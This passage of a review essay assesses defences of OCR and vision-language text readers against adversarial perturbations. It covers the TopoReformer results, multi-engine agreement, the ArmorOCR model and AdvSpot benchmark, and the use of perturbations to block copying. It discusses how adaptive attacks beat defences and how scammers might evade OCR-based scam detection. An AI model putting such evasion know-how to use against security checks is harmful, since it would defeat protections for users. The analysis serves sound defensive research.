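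*Keep It Real* provides the best evidence that compression can really remove perturbations. Some learned compression models fill in realistic detail when they rebuild an image. Classifiers that were given images rebuilt by two such models lost only a little accuracy under attacks that took the compression into account. It isn't clear that this would work for text, because changes in detail that wouldn't matter in a patch of grass could make a 3 look like an 8.

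### Defences tested on text readers

*A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences for text readers into preprocessing, detection of tampered text, and methods from adversarial research in general. Preprocessing is the easiest to test. Chen and Xu did so in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, applying three kinds of blur, black and white speckles, JPEG compression at quality 20 and a watermark-removal method to their adversarial images. Some images still fooled the recogniser after compression, and those with watermark-like perturbations did so more often. The speckles damaged the images too much to justify the protection they gave.

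A short search found only one test from 2025 or 2026 in which the attacker knew the defence and the images contained text. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan et al., 2025) cleans images with a network trained to preserve the overall structure of the data, such as which parts are connected and where there are loops, on the assumption that a perturbation disturbs individual pixels but not this structure. The paper tests the defence on single handwritten digits (MNIST) and letters (EMNIST), using two kinds of informed attack and a combination of both.

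| Attack | Success on digits | Success on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over random transformations | 9.2% | 28.3% |
| Averaging and backward approximation | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| Backward approximation alone | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Without the defence, each attack succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective against the first two attacks and attribute the pattern to how it reshapes the gradients. The last row matters more, because an attacker will choose the attack that works best. Adding the averaging step also shouldn't make a well-tuned attack so much weaker, so the lower rates are probably due more to poorly tuned attacks than to the defence.

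Some of their other tests used attacks too weak to show whether the defence works. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, the undefended digit classifier still had an F1 score of 96.6 per cent. The defence raised this to 97.6 per cent, but the attack had done hardly any damage.

Kumar and colleagues report whole-word results only for the watermark attack from *FAWA*, on five recognisers. The defence reduced the attack's success from nearly 100 per cent to between 44 and 88 per cent. These rates count only images read as the attacker's chosen text, so some of the others may still have been misread. On Rosetta, where the attack succeeded least often, the defended system read 86 per cent of characters correctly. If errors were independent, it would read fewer than half of all five-letter words without a mistake.

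Adversarial training has a better record on image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues could not weaken Mądry and colleagues' claims for it, although accuracy on small photographs was only 47 per cent under perturbations of up to 8/255. Song and Shmatikov point out that adversarial training is harder to apply to OCR, because the output can be any string and no training set can cover every misreading. Athalye and colleagues also note that training on one kind of perturbation gives only limited robustness to others, so a recogniser trained on faint noise may still misread text under an adversarial watermark.

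Another option is to run several OCR engines and accept a text only if they agree. This should stop many targeted attacks, because a second model seldom gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. In *MissClick*, the strongest targeted attack transferred between two screen-reading models 3.4 per cent of the time in one direction and 8.7 per cent in the other. But an attacker who knows which engines the system uses can optimise against all of them at once. Balkanski and colleagues also successfully attacked cheque-reading software that compared two readings.

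Requiring two engines to agree also creates manual work. If the engines read 98 and 97 per cent of clean lines correctly and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 5 per cent of those lines, and a person has to check each one. An attacker who only wants to cause delays can do so by making the engines disagree. A short search found no test of this defence, or of adversarial training, on current text readers against an attacker who knew which defence was in use.

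Such tests matter most when OCR is part of a security system. *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that detects scam pages from their appearance and from the text that Tesseract reads in a screenshot. On scam pages from the live web, it catches over 99 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms. This result doesn't measure how well the extension would work if scammers perturbed their text to mislead Tesseract.

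### ArmorOCR and AdvSpot

The word "adversarial" doesn't always refer to computed perturbations. *ArmorOCR*, a paper from August 2026, introduces a model of the same name and a benchmark, AdvSpot, with 383 images of text that people can read but models often can't. The text may be mirrored, tiny, built from dots or symbols, or blended into an AI-generated picture. The researchers collected tens of thousands of real-world candidates and kept only text regions that two people had annotated identically. This agreement is good evidence that the text is readable, although the annotators were looking for it.

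None of the 13 types of text is described as the product of a gradient attack. The closest is image-processing damage, which includes blur, compression and added noise, but nothing suggests that anyone optimised the noise against a model. The training images came from ordinary rendering and image-processing software, with AI image generators for the blended text.

The training starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. In the first stage, a copy of the model receives a more legible version of each image, such as a shrunken or rotated one, along with the correct text. The model being trained receives only the original image and learns to match the copy's output. The second stage rewards the model for finding text, reading it and answering questions about it. The table gives the percentage of AdvSpot questions answered correctly.

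| Type of text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7 | 82.9 |
| Built from symbols | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| Built from lines | 2.9 | 54.3 |
| Mirrored | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Low contrast | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Stylised letters | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| All types | 29.8 | 57.1 |

The overall gain is large. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the other models, scored 47.6 per cent. The two small declines amount to one question each. The model also improved from 7.5 to 59.3 per cent on 400 images made with generators and patterns it had not seen in training. These images came from the same broad families as the training images, so the result doesn't show that the model can read entirely new kinds of difficult text.

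The result also doesn't show that the model resists gradient attacks, because the researchers didn't try any. The model reads the original image in a single pass, without any new step that might block gradients or remove a perturbation. Someone with its weights could therefore attack it in the same way as the original Qwen model, though it's unknown whether the training makes that harder.

### Protecting text from being copied

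When a publisher perturbs text to stop people from copying it with OCR, the usual roles are reversed: the perturbation is the defence, and the person running the OCR software is the attacker. Athalye and colleagues observe that breaking a defence takes only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. The publisher's perturbation therefore has to defeat every OCR system a copier might use, including systems that don't exist yet.

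If a perturbation has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of ten OCR systems, and the systems fail independently, it will defeat all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Real systems resemble each other, so the true figure may be higher, but the publisher's protection still depends on the system that reads the text best, not on the average. Deng and colleagues' background tile hid nearly all text from CRAFT, but someone copying the text could use DBNet, which still found most of it.

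The published page doesn't change, so the copier can also adapt by cleaning it, rescaling it or trying another engine as often as necessary. The copier can also cut the tile out of a margin, put it behind known text, and train a model to read the result. No published study seems to have tried this, but related evidence suggests that it would work. After further training, a model that Peng and colleagues tested could read most disguised text, and the gains on AdvSpot were similar for some types of text. In both cases, people could read text that the model missed before the training, which is the situation a publisher wants to create.

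The evidence therefore supports protection only against particular systems at particular times. Even the identity-card perturbations that fooled Baidu's service every time were plainly visible, and that result covers only one commercial service. Deterring large-scale copying is a more modest aim and easier to defend. Someone who wants to copy a million pages needs a cheap method that works without supervision, so a perturbation that forces them to clean pages or train a new reader may deter them. This could help with an exam paper that has to stay private for a day, but it offers little protection for a novel that will be online for ten years.
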